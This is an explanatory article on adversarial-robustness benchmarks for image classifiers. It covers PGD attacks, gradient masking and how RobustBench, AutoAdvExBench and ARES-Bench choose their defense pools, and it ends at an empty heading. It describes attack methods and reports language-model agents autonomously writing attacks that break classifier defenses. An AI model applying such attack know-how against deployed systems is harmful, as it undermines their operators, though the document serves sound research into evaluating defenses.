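# Robustness benchmarks for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: how defense pools are chosen and why held-out models matter

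## What a robustness score measures and where models enter the test

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture with small, deliberate changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. Many papers propose a defense, which is a classifier, or a way of training or wrapping one, meant to label such pictures correctly. A robustness benchmark runs attacks on a collection of defended classifiers and measures how often each still returns the right label.

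Researchers usually design an attack and choose its settings while testing it on particular classifiers. If the attack works less well on other classifiers, they will look more robust than they are.

Most of this work uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has small colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Its test set contains 10,000 images. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that benchmarks use has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacking a CIFAR-10 model takes far less computing, and researchers test defenses on CIFAR-10 much more often.

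### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust must specify the attacker it is robust against. This specification is usually called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the benchmarks covered here, the attacker's goal is normally to make the classifier output any wrong label. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes the attack white-box. The attacker's capability is defined by a limit on how much the image may change.

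Three limits on how much an attacker may change an image recur, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that includes all three. The most common limit on CIFAR-10 lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values move by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight levels up or down in the ordinary 0-to-255 coding. The corresponding limit on ImageNet is 4/255. The other CIFAR-10 limit caps the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the summed squared changes) at 0.5. An attacker who spreads that distance evenly can move each value by only about 2.3 levels, but one who changes a single value can move it by 127. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different attacks, so a score under one does not determine the score under the other.

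These limits are small so that the correct label stays the same. They are a simplification, since attackers of a deployed system don't have to respect them. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that a model that fails within these limits will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

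### Why every measured score is an upper bound

Take a classifier $f$, test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and the set $\Delta$ of changes that the threat model allows. The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no allowed change causes an error:

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\}$$

Leaving the picture alone is also an allowed change, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error.

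Nobody can try every $\delta$, and exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size, so an attack searches for one $\delta$ that produces an error. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the image counts as robust, even though the search may have missed a $\delta$ that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

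Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images and, with no attack, mislabels only image 10. Attack A finds changes that make it mislabel images 1, 2 and 3 as well, which leaves six correct and a score of 60%. Attack B, run separately, succeeds on images 2, 3 and 4 and also gives 60%. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, only five stay correct and the score falls to 50%. If image 5 also has a successful change that neither attack finds, the true score is 40%, but A and B together still give 50%.

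Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image in this way, instead of averaging each attack over the whole test set. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, follows the same rule. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

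The same network can get very different robustness scores under different attacks. In *CIFAR10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a defended network and invited outsiders to attack it. While they kept the weights secret, the best attack on their list, which they had computed on a different network, left it 63.39% accurate. Once the weights were public, a single-step white-box attack reduced accuracy to 55.55%, and a 20-step attack reduced it to 47.04%. Ten random restarts of the 20-step attack gave 45.21%, and a differently built attack from August 2018 gave 44.71%, so nearly eleven points of the single-step score came from the weakness of that attack.

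Some researchers instead prove a lower bound, a share of images on which no allowed change can fool the classifier. Croce and colleagues leave such bounds out of their benchmark because they often fall far below the true value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defense.

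### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. PGD also needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the picture, which shows whether raising each colour value slightly would raise or lower the loss. When there is a limit on how much each colour value can change, the attack runs as follows.

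1. Start from a random picture within the allowed distance of the original.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project: return any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range.
5. Go back to the second step, for a set number of rounds, and then check the label.

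In symbols, with step size $\alpha$, loss $L$ and projection $\Pi$, each round computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

Say a colour value is 120 and the limit is 8, so it must stay between 112 and 128. The random start puts it at 123. With steps of 2 and a gradient that stays positive it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection returns to 128. (Despite the name, the attack climbs, because it wants a high loss.)

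Whoever runs the attack chooses the step size, the number of rounds, the number of restarts and the loss, and these choices affect the result. Croce and Hein found that the result depends strongly on the step size. They also found that with a fixed step the loss often stops improving after a few rounds, so a large number of rounds is poor evidence of a strong attack.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

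$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the most damaging allowed change to each training image, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. The larger of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained against a seven-step PGD attack, correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255. They called this far from satisfactory, but the method has lasted. Athalye and colleagues attacked it a year later and could not invalidate its claims.

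### Gradient masking

PGD goes wrong when the gradient carries no useful information. A defense that causes this, without removing the adversarial examples, masks its gradients.

The simplest case is a defense that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the classifier. Values of 115 and 116 both become 128. Because such tiny changes to the input don't affect the output, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in. Adversarial examples still exist, though. Lowering 115 by the permitted 8 levels gives 107, which rounds to 96, so the classifier sees a change of 32. Athalye and colleagues get round such defenses by running the image through the rounding step as usual but computing the gradient as if the step were absent. This gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough over many iterations.

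Masking can also be accidental. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 model whose logits (the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities) were so large that the probability of the correct label was 1 to within machine precision. The cross-entropy gradient therefore vanished for almost every colour value, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, but that alone made the measurement much more accurate.

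A defense may be masking its gradients if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, if an attack without access to gradients beats one that has them, or if an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Athalye and colleagues list these warning signs but say they may not catch every case. They found that seven of nine defenses from a single 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one in part.

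### Three things that can overfit

Overfitting means doing well on the cases used for training or tuning and worse on new cases of the same kind. In robustness testing, the classifier, the defense or the attack can overfit, and each needs a different fix.

A classifier can overfit to its training images, and testing it on unseen images reveals this.

A defense can overfit to a known attack, so it needs to be tested with a different one. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples from a single-step attack with a large perturbation limit. The networks learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness against PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defense with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is reputed to be the strongest available, because it probably is no longer the strongest against that defense.

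An attack can overfit to the models on which its designers tuned it. It then works less well on some other models, and their robustness scores come out too high, even if the people who built those defenses were honest and had never seen the attack. Testing on more images will not reveal this, because the attack may miss the same weakness on every one of them. Carlini and colleagues explained in 2019 that researchers had adapted existing attacks and their settings only to existing defenses, so there was a good chance that the attacks would work poorly or fail on a new one. Croce and colleagues later noted that it had become common to test new attacks on the same two well-known defended models, and they thought some attacks might already overfit to them.

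How well an attack works with a given loss function can depend on the model, even when the average results hide this. Croce and Hein compared two loss functions on 43 defended models. One was the plain margin between the logits of the correct label and its nearest rival, and the other was a scale-invariant version, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. For the most consistently strong version of standard PGD, average robust accuracy was nearly the same, at 50.42% with the plain margin and 50.47% with the scale-invariant version. On individual models, the plain margin did up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better. Someone who tuned an attack on a few models where the two losses perform equally could pick either, and would discover a bad choice only after testing a model where they differ.

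In Croce and Hein's version of PGD, the user chooses only the number of rounds. The attack halves its step when, among other conditions, fewer than 75% of the recent steps have raised the loss. The designers fixed that 75% threshold once for all models instead of setting it for each one, so whether it suits a model built later is an empirical question.

### Development pool, held-out pool, model family

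The defense pool is the set of defended models on which people design or test an attack. It has two parts. The development pool contains every model that influenced the attack, whether through training, the choice of a setting or the decision to keep one attack and drop another. The held-out pool contains models that had no such influence and are used only for testing. If a designer changes the attack because of its result on a held-out model, that model belongs to the development pool from then on.

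A held-out model is also a weak test if it closely resembles the development models. A model family is a group of models that share a defense idea, a training recipe, extra training data or an architecture, so attacks tend to perform similarly on them. Families are large in this field. When Croce and colleagues reviewed their leaderboard, the best entries were still improved variants of PGD adversarial training, and all the downloadable models used versions of two related architectures. An attack developed on one of these models faces an easier test on another of them than on a defense built on a different principle.

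Generalizing to new models is therefore different from generalizing to new images. A score on the CIFAR-10 test set is based on 10,000 images. If the designers tuned the attack on four models, the evidence that it works on a fifth comes from four cases, or effectively fewer if some of those models are closely related.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) replaces PGD's fixed update rule with a small neural network that learns which way to move the colour values. An attack trained on 1,000 test images did about as well over all 10,000 as one trained on the full set. Success against new defenses was less certain, which Yang and colleagues attributed to possible overfitting to the defenses used in training. To reduce this, they trained on four defenses and, in every round, set one aside and rewarded the attack for succeeding on that one too. The defense set aside still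 belongs to the development pool, because its results steer the training. The held-out pool consisted of four other defenses not used in training. The change improved the attack's results on that pool by around a tenth of a percentage point. Every model involved had used adversarial training, so the experiment covers new models but hardly a new kind of defense.

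## How benchmark builders choose their models

A test can show that an attack fails on a kind of defense only if the pool includes that kind. Attack designers can avoid a lot of training by downloading models from a public collection, but the collection's entry rules then limit which kinds of defense they can test against.

Early collections of defenses were small or fell out of date. Croce and colleagues describe two that came before RobustBench. A 2020 benchmark by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues covered five CIFAR-10 defenses and missed some of the best ones. The RobustML website published defenders' claims and relied on outsiders to test them with attacks, but outsiders did this too rarely to keep the site current.

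### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench started from the models that Croce and Hein had attacked with AutoAttack. Most of its entries come from papers at the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. Authors can also submit a model by running the project's test code and filling in a form with the results, the architecture and any extra training data used. The maintainers then repeat the test independently.

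Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions, all meant to exclude defenses that make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust.

The classifier's gradients must generally be non-zero, which rules out defenses such as input rounding. An attacker can instead use only the classifier's outputs, but such attacks are weaker. The workaround that Athalye and colleagues use must be adapted to each defense, so it is hard to standardize. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defense that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

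The forward pass, the computation from picture to label, must be deterministic. Some defenses add random noise or apply a random transformation, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs, and robust accuracy needs a new definition. Attackers usually average the gradient over many random draws, but that isn't always enough. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that some proofs of robustness depend on it, but they exclude it because it makes gradient estimates noisy and standard attacks much less effective.

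The classifier must not run an optimization loop while it classifies, as some defenses do when they adjust each image over many steps before labelling it. A white-box attack then needs the gradient through all those steps, which is very difficult to compute or requires an extreme amount of computation. Attackers usually have to design special loss functions for each such defense.

Croce and colleagues excluded some defenses to keep their test reliable. They knew of no standard attack that works well across those defenses, and they conceded that leaving them out could bias the leaderboard. They also promised to lift the three restrictions if a reliable standard test appeared. Their software package's description still listed all three in May 2026.

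RobustBench's rules admit only models on which its maintainers already expected standard attacks to work. A good result for AutoAttack there is therefore not evidence that it generalizes to randomized defenses or to defenses that clean up the image before classifying it.

The images are fixed as well. The CIFAR-10 test uses all 10,000 test images, and the ImageNet test uses a set of 5,000 from the 50,000 validation images. Each ImageNet image therefore accounts for 0.02 percentage points, so the two highest ImageNet entries, at 59.68% and 59.56%, differ by six correctly classified images.

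### What the RobustBench lists contain

In May 2026 the package offered 75 defended CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 limit, from 45 papers or code releases, and 20 for the Euclidean limit. It also offered 29 ImageNet models for the 4/255 limit, from 13 sources. The full leaderboard has a few more models, including some whose authors don't want to distribute them. None of the downloadable models in these lists dates from after 2024.

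Most of the 75 CIFAR-10 models have similar architectures. Sixty contain a WideResNet, a convolutional network with extra-wide layers, and another 12 are residual networks of related designs. The remaining three, all from one paper, are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention.

The ten highest CIFAR-10 entries come from seven papers, and all ten contain a WideResNet. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, holds second and seventh place. Its two entries are probably modified versions of the models in first and fourth place, since they share those models' architectures and have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images (93.60% against 93.68%, and 93.24% against 93.27%). The entries in sixth and eighth place combine a WideResNet with a second network. The other six are ordinary single networks from four papers.

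Many entries also share a source of training data, because researchers often enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set with synthetic images from an image generator. The titles or identifiers of 15 entries, including three in the top ten, refer to generated data. The true number may well be higher, since the list doesn't give each model's training data. The leaderboard has an "extra data" column, but it can exclude synthetic images. In 2021 it marked the third-place model as using no extra data, although that model had trained on additional synthetic images.

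The ImageNet list has more varied architectures but fewer independent sources. Nine of its 29 entries contain a Swin Transformer, a hierarchical type of transformer, and seven others use ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Seven more are residual networks, and the remaining six are other types of transformer. The top ten entries come from only five papers, and a single paper supplied six of the 29. MeanSparse is in third and sixth place, again just below models with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy.

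### AutoAdvExBench

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, built their pool from the research literature at large. They wanted to know whether a large language model can break defenses on its own, so they needed many different defenses with code that still runs. In the version of March 2025 they describe this selection:

1. They collected almost all of the 612,495 papers that researchers had uploaded to arXiv in ten years.
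2. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples.
3. The language model GPT-4o, working from a few examples, picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team accepted many false positives here in order to miss few defenses.
4. The team dropped papers that didn't link to public code and went through the rest by hand. They kept 211 that were certainly defenses and that differed from one another.
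5. They tried to run the code. Most of it still failed after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They could reproduce 46 papers.

The 46 papers produced 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses exist in more than one version. The published list of papers repeats two titles, so there appear to be 44 distinct papers.

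Adversarial training has dozens of variants, whose differences matter for training but not for attacks. An attack that works on one will very probably work on the others, so the team removed near-duplicates by hand and aimed to include only one or a few. The final list still has several, including TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean and altered pictures, and a method that perturbs the network's weights during training.

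They also added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course. These are published defenses that were rewritten for the course to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

In the test, a language-model agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and may also receive the paper. It then writes and runs its own attack, which can change each pixel by at most 8/255 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is twice RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy without one.

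The March version of *AutoAdvExBench* tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others. The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added the newer Claude Opus 4 and a combination of agents.

| Agent | Teaching-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
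| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on the real defenses is uncertain. The March text gives it as 6 of 51, or about 13%, while a figure caption gives 9 of 51, or 17%. Neither count matches 13% exactly, since 6 of 51 is 11.8%. The conference version keeps 13%.

These results are from 2025, and none for a 2026 model appears to be public. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's public collection of attack logs, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The April 2026 preprint *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still quotes the March 2025 figures. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do, but they show how much a result can depend on the pool.

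Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching-style defenses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. On the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, breaking 11, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 75% to 13%. Someone who used the teaching-style defenses as a development pool would have chosen the agent that did worse on the real ones. The two agents differed by only a handful of defenses in each pool, so the reversal could be partly luck, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop is much too large for luck to explain.

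Most of the drop seems to come from difficulty working with the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get only 31 of the 51 real defenses to accept an image and return class probabilities in the required form, and it got gradients for only 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, largely because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. These problems have little to do with how robust a classifier is, and an expert might overcome them with patience.

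Some of the real defenses are also so robust that the test is unlikely to count them as broken. Croce and colleagues list TRADES at 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.08% under attack. The second figure is above 42.46%, half of the first, so AutoAttack would not pass AutoAdvExBench's test on this model. Seven of the papers in AutoAdvExBench also have models in RobustBench's downloadable CIFAR-10 list, and all of those models keep more than half of their clean accuracy under attack, so an agent as good as AutoAttack would fail on them too. The 13% therefore reflects both hard-to-use code and defenses that resist attack.

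Carlini and colleagues also note that other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defenses. Those attacks may be in a language model's training data, in which case the defenses are not fully held out. The team didn't consider this a major problem, because success rates were low and giving the model the attack paper didn't help much. But they tested the models of the time, and a more capable model might make better use of the published attacks.

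### ARES-Bench

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, chose models to compare architectures and training methods. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, contains 55 ImageNet classifiers, some of them convolutional networks and some transformers. The classifiers cover four kinds of training: ordinary supervised training, pre-training on a larger dataset, self-supervised training (which needs no labels), and adversarial training.

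Only adversarial training is a defense in the sense used here. The benchmark includes the other models because it also measures accuracy on naturally difficult pictures, such as sketches, blurred photographs and objects from unusual angles. An attack's average over all 55 models would therefore mix defended and undefended classifiers.

Liu and colleagues trained some of the models themselves. An earlier benchmark, RobustART, had used matching training settings for its models so that a difference in robustness could be traced to the architecture. Liu and colleagues object that this produced weaker models and left the benchmark without the best available ones. They tuned the training of their own models instead, which produced stronger defenses but made the comparison less controlled.

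Liu and colleagues also measure each model at several perturbation sizes. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' different limits on perturbation size.

Four of ARES-Bench's adversarially trained models are also on RobustBench's ImageNet list, in second, fifth, eighth and eleventh place. The MeanSparse entries in third and sixth place match two of these four. Someone who develops an attack on RobustBench's ImageNet models and then tests it on ARES-Bench would be testing partly on the same networks.

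### The pools compared

| Pool | Source | Filters | Size | Kinds left out | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mostly conference papers, plus submissions | Non-zero gradients, no randomness, no optimization loop | 75 downloadable models from 45 sources | Randomized defenses, input rounding, optimization during classification | Listed separately |
| RobustBench, ImageNet, 4/255 | Same | Same | 29 downloadable models from 13 sources | Same | Listed separately |
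| AutoAdvExBench, real code | 612,495 arXiv papers | Topic, public code, variety, code that runs | 51 implementations | Defenses without working public code | Mostly removed by hand, but distinct versions of a defense stay |
| AutoAdvExBench, teaching-style | Google self-study course | Simple, readable code | 24 implementations | Ordinary research code | Probably many pairs |
| ARES-Bench | ImageNet classifiers, some trained for the benchmark | Architecture and type of training | 55 models | Defenses that clean up or reject pictures | Related models included for comparison |

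The entry about pairs in the teaching-style pool is an inference from the published results. Before any attack, 22 of the pool's 24 defenses fall into 11 pairs with the same accuracy to three decimal places. Many of these pairs are probably two versions of one classifier, in which case the pool provides less evidence than 24 separate defenses would.

Only seven papers appear in both RobustBench and the real-code part of AutoAdvExBench, a small share of either collection. Many of the other defenses in AutoAdvExBench either use methods that RobustBench's rules exclude, such as random transformations of the input, or do a different job, such as detecting and rejecting altered images. AutoAdvExBench is therefore a harder held-out test for an attack developed on RobustBench, but a standard attack would need adapting before it could run on many of these defenses.

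### How the selection rules bias a pool

Requiring working code removes a large share of the candidates. AutoAdvExBench lost 165 of its 211 papers at that step, leaving 46 (22%). Old software was a common reason for failure, which suggests that older defenses were more likely to drop out. It is unknown whether the missing defenses were easier or harder to break than the remaining ones. The team stresses that failing to run a paper's code is not evidence of an error in the paper.

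Code that runs may still not match the original defense. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified some defenses, and that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't prove the original defense is broken. One implementation in their results, of a defense called DISCO, is only 8.9% accurate before any attack, so it almost certainly isn't working as its designers intended.

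Choosing only highly ranked models causes a different problem, because the ranking depends on an attack. Suppose two models both have a true robust accuracy of 50%. If the attack misses weaknesses on 1% of the images for one model and 6% for the other, they score 51% and 56%. The second model ranks higher only because the attack works less well on it. A pool of top-ranked models will tend to contain more such cases than a random sample, and its scores will be too high on average.

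A pool drawn only from the downloadable models will also lack the defenses that failed. In late 2020, the RobustBench website listed four published CIFAR-10 defenses that AutoAttack had reduced to 1.35% accuracy or less, and eight more that scored between 18% and 41%. None of the twelve is in the current downloadable list, where the lowest defended model scores 41.44%. Because researchers had published them as defenses, at least some had presumably looked robust under a weaker test, so they could help attack designers distinguish a strong attack from a weak one.

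Counting variants separately gives some research groups more weight than others. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, 20 papers supply 50 of the 75 models, and one paper supplies five. The extra weight can change which attack looks better. Suppose attack A lowers accuracy by 0.5 points more than attack B on each of five variants of one defense, but by 0.3 points less on each of four unrelated defenses. Averaged over all nine models, A is ahead by 0.14 points, but B is ahead by the same amount if the five variants count as one defense.

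AutoAdvExBench has some of the same problem despite its manual filtering. At least one agent broke 14 of the 51 real implementations, but three of those are versions of one defense, mixup inference, and two are versions of another, SABRE.

Variants also weaken a held-out test. Splitting the 75 CIFAR-10 models randomly into two halves would leave about 43% of the held-out models with at least one model from the same paper in the development half. Keeping each paper's models together would prevent this, but a MeanSparse entry could still end up in a different half from the network it modifies, as could models from two papers that use the same generated images. Finding those links requires checking how each model was made.

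## What statistical theory says about tuning on a few models

In an ordinary accuracy test, researchers choose a classifier and judge it on a sample of test images. When researchers tune an attack, they choose among attacks and judge them on a sample of defended models. The standard theorems about overfitting apply in both cases, but a test set has thousands of images, while a development pool may have only four models.

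### A bound for a fixed list of attacks

Suppose a designer has $K$ candidate attacks, perhaps one attack with $K$ different settings, and tries each on $n$ defended models. Let $s_a(f)$ be the robust accuracy that attack $a$ measures for model $f$, as a number between 0 and 1. A stronger attack gives a lower number. The designer can compute the average over the pool,

$$\hat S(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_a(f_j)$$

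but wants to know $S(a)$, the average over the whole population of models on which people will later use the attack. Assume for now that the $n$ models are independent random draws from that population, and that the designer fixed the list of candidates before seeing them.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, limits the chance that these two averages are far apart for any one attack:

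$$\Pr\big(|\hat S(a)-S(a)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The designer will pick whichever attack looks best, so the guarantee must cover all $K$ candidates at once. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which here is $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

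$$|\hat S(a)-S(a)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the same inequality, with classifiers as the candidates and test images as the sample. For $\delta=0.05$ it gives these values:

| Sample | One attack, fixed in advance | Best of 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 models | 0.68 | 1.15 |
| 50 models | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 images | 0.014 | 0.023 |

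Two robust accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.15 on the difference rules out nothing. With 50 models and a pool average of 45%, the bound still allows a population average anywhere from 12% to 78%. Reducing the bound to 0.05 for 1,000 candidates would take about 2,120 independent models, but RobustBench offers 75 for the most common CIFAR-10 perturbation limit.

The last row covers new images for a single model, so its small values don't show how well an attack will work on new models.

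The number of candidates matters much less than the number of models, because $K$ appears only inside a logarithm. With 50 models, trying a million attacks instead of 1,000 raises the bound from 0.33 to 0.42.

These are worst-case limits. They give the largest gap the pool can't rule out. The actual gap may be far smaller, but only tests on held-out models can show whether it is.

Even a tight bound would cover only the average across models, but a benchmark publishes a score for each model. Suppose an attack works perfectly on 95% of defenses and fails badly on the other 5%. A designer who picks four models at random has a $0.95^4$, or 81%, chance of including none on which the attack fails. With 50 models, the chance is 8%.

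### When the candidates hardly differ

The bound allows for scores anywhere between 0 and 1, but the candidates may give nearly the same score on every model. For each model, take the lowest score that any candidate achieves, and call the amount by which attack $a$ exceeds it the excess robust accuracy, $d_a(f)$. If the candidates never differ by more than $r$ on any model, this excess lies between 0 and $r$. Dividing it by $r$ gives a number between 0 and 1, to which the earlier derivation applies. Multiplying back gives

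$$|\hat D(a)-D(a)|\le r\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat D$ and $D$ are the pool and population averages of the excess. If 1,000 candidates always stay within one percentage point of each other, the bound for 50 models falls from 33 points to a third of a point. For four models it is 1.15 points, which is no help, since the excess can't be more than one point anyway.

This is why the gap between development and held-out models can be tiny within one model family. If every candidate attack does about equally well on every member of the family, the choice of attack hardly matters there, so a small gap is weak evidence that the chosen attack will do well on models outside the family.

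The value of $r$ can be much larger in a more varied pool. It was much larger for the two loss functions that Croce and Hein compared, which gave nearly equal results on average but very different results on some models.

The excess also leaves out any weakness that all the candidates miss. If a defense masks its gradients and every candidate needs useful gradients, the candidates may all give the same wrong result.

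### Attacks with continuous settings

A step size or a threshold can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many candidates and $\ln K$ is infinite. Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, address this case for algorithms in general. They treat each problem the algorithm has to solve as one member of the sample. For an attack, a problem would be a defended model with its test images.

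Their argument is easiest to follow with one setting. Suppose that, on any given model, the score changes at no more than $k$ values of the setting and is constant between them. With $n$ models there are at most $nk$ such values, which divide the setting's range into at most $nk+1$ intervals. All values within an interval give identical results on the whole pool, so the designer has at most $nk+1$ distinguishable choices, however finely the setting can be adjusted.

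Balcan and colleagues extend this to several settings and to scores that vary smoothly within each region. In their theorem, two measures of complexity replace $\ln K$, and the number of boundaries enters only through its logarithm. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee holds whether a person or a program does the tuning, so it is useful for attack design, where much of the tuning is informal.

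They apply the theorem to tasks such as aligning DNA sequences and clustering data, but not to attacks on classifiers. Getting a number for an attack would first require working out $k$, which could be enormous if the attack runs a deep network hundreds of times.

A more flexible attack can also overfit more easily. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the settings can memorize solutions to the training problems. An attack that stored a successful perturbation for every image and every development model would score perfectly on those images and models but might fail on any others. The small neural network that Yang and colleagues trained as an attack is nowhere near that extreme, but it has far more adjustable numbers than ordinary PGD.

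### Related models count for less

Models from the same family aren't the independent draws we have assumed so far, because an attack that does unusually badly on one will probably do badly on the others.

Suppose an attack's scores on different models all have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

For independent models it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent models that would give an equally precise average, called the effective sample size, is therefore

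$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Fifty models with $\rho=0.5$ count as 1.96 independent models. Adding more models with the same $\rho$ barely helps, because the count never exceeds two. At $\rho=0.1$, 50 models count as about eight.

Spreading the models over several families greatly increases the effective size, because a model from a new family adds more information than another variant from a family already in the pool. If 50 models come from ten unrelated families of five, with $\rho=0.5$ inside each family and no correlation between families, the effective size is $50/(1+4\times0.5)$, or about 17.

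Putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the earlier bound gives only a rough guide, because the formula concerns variance and Hoeffding's inequality requires independence. Nobody knows $\rho$ for the usual pools, and it could differ between attacks.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) faces the same difficulty with attacks that use several surrogate models at once to fool an unseen target. It rejects the assumption that surrogates behave independently, because models trained on similar tasks tend to get the easy images right and the hard ones wrong. It also finds the existing theorems for dependent data either too loose or too specific about the kind of dependence.

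### The error goes in one direction

Tuning an attack on a model can't push the model's score below its true robust accuracy on the tested images, because every adversarial example the attack finds is a real misclassification.

Tuning an attack on only some of the models on a leaderboard therefore makes the other models look more robust than they are, while the models used for tuning get the most accurate scores. This differs from tuning a classifier on the test images, which inflates the score of the tuned classifier itself.

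Write the measured score of a model as $M(f)=R(f)+e(f)$, where $R(f)$ is its true robust accuracy and $e(f)\ge 0$ is the share of images on which the attack misses a weakness. Suppose model A is in the development pool and model B is not:

| Model | Role | True robust accuracy | Missed by the attack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Development pool | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| B | Outside | 49% | 2 points | 51% |

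A is one point better, but the leaderboard puts B one point ahead. If the attack missed two points on both models, A would still lead, by 52% to 51%. A weak attack can therefore rank models correctly if it is about equally weak on all of them. The order reverses when the difference in missed weaknesses is larger than the true difference between the models.

Averaging over more models doesn't remove this error, because $e(f)$ is never negative, so errors on different models can't cancel. Running a second attack helps, because it can lower $e(f)$ but never raise it.

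A designer who ran all $K$ candidate attacks on every new model would have no selection to overfit, although weaknesses that all the candidates miss would remain. AutoAttack does this with four attacks. Running 1,000 would usually take too much compute, so designers have to choose.

### Using held-out models more than once

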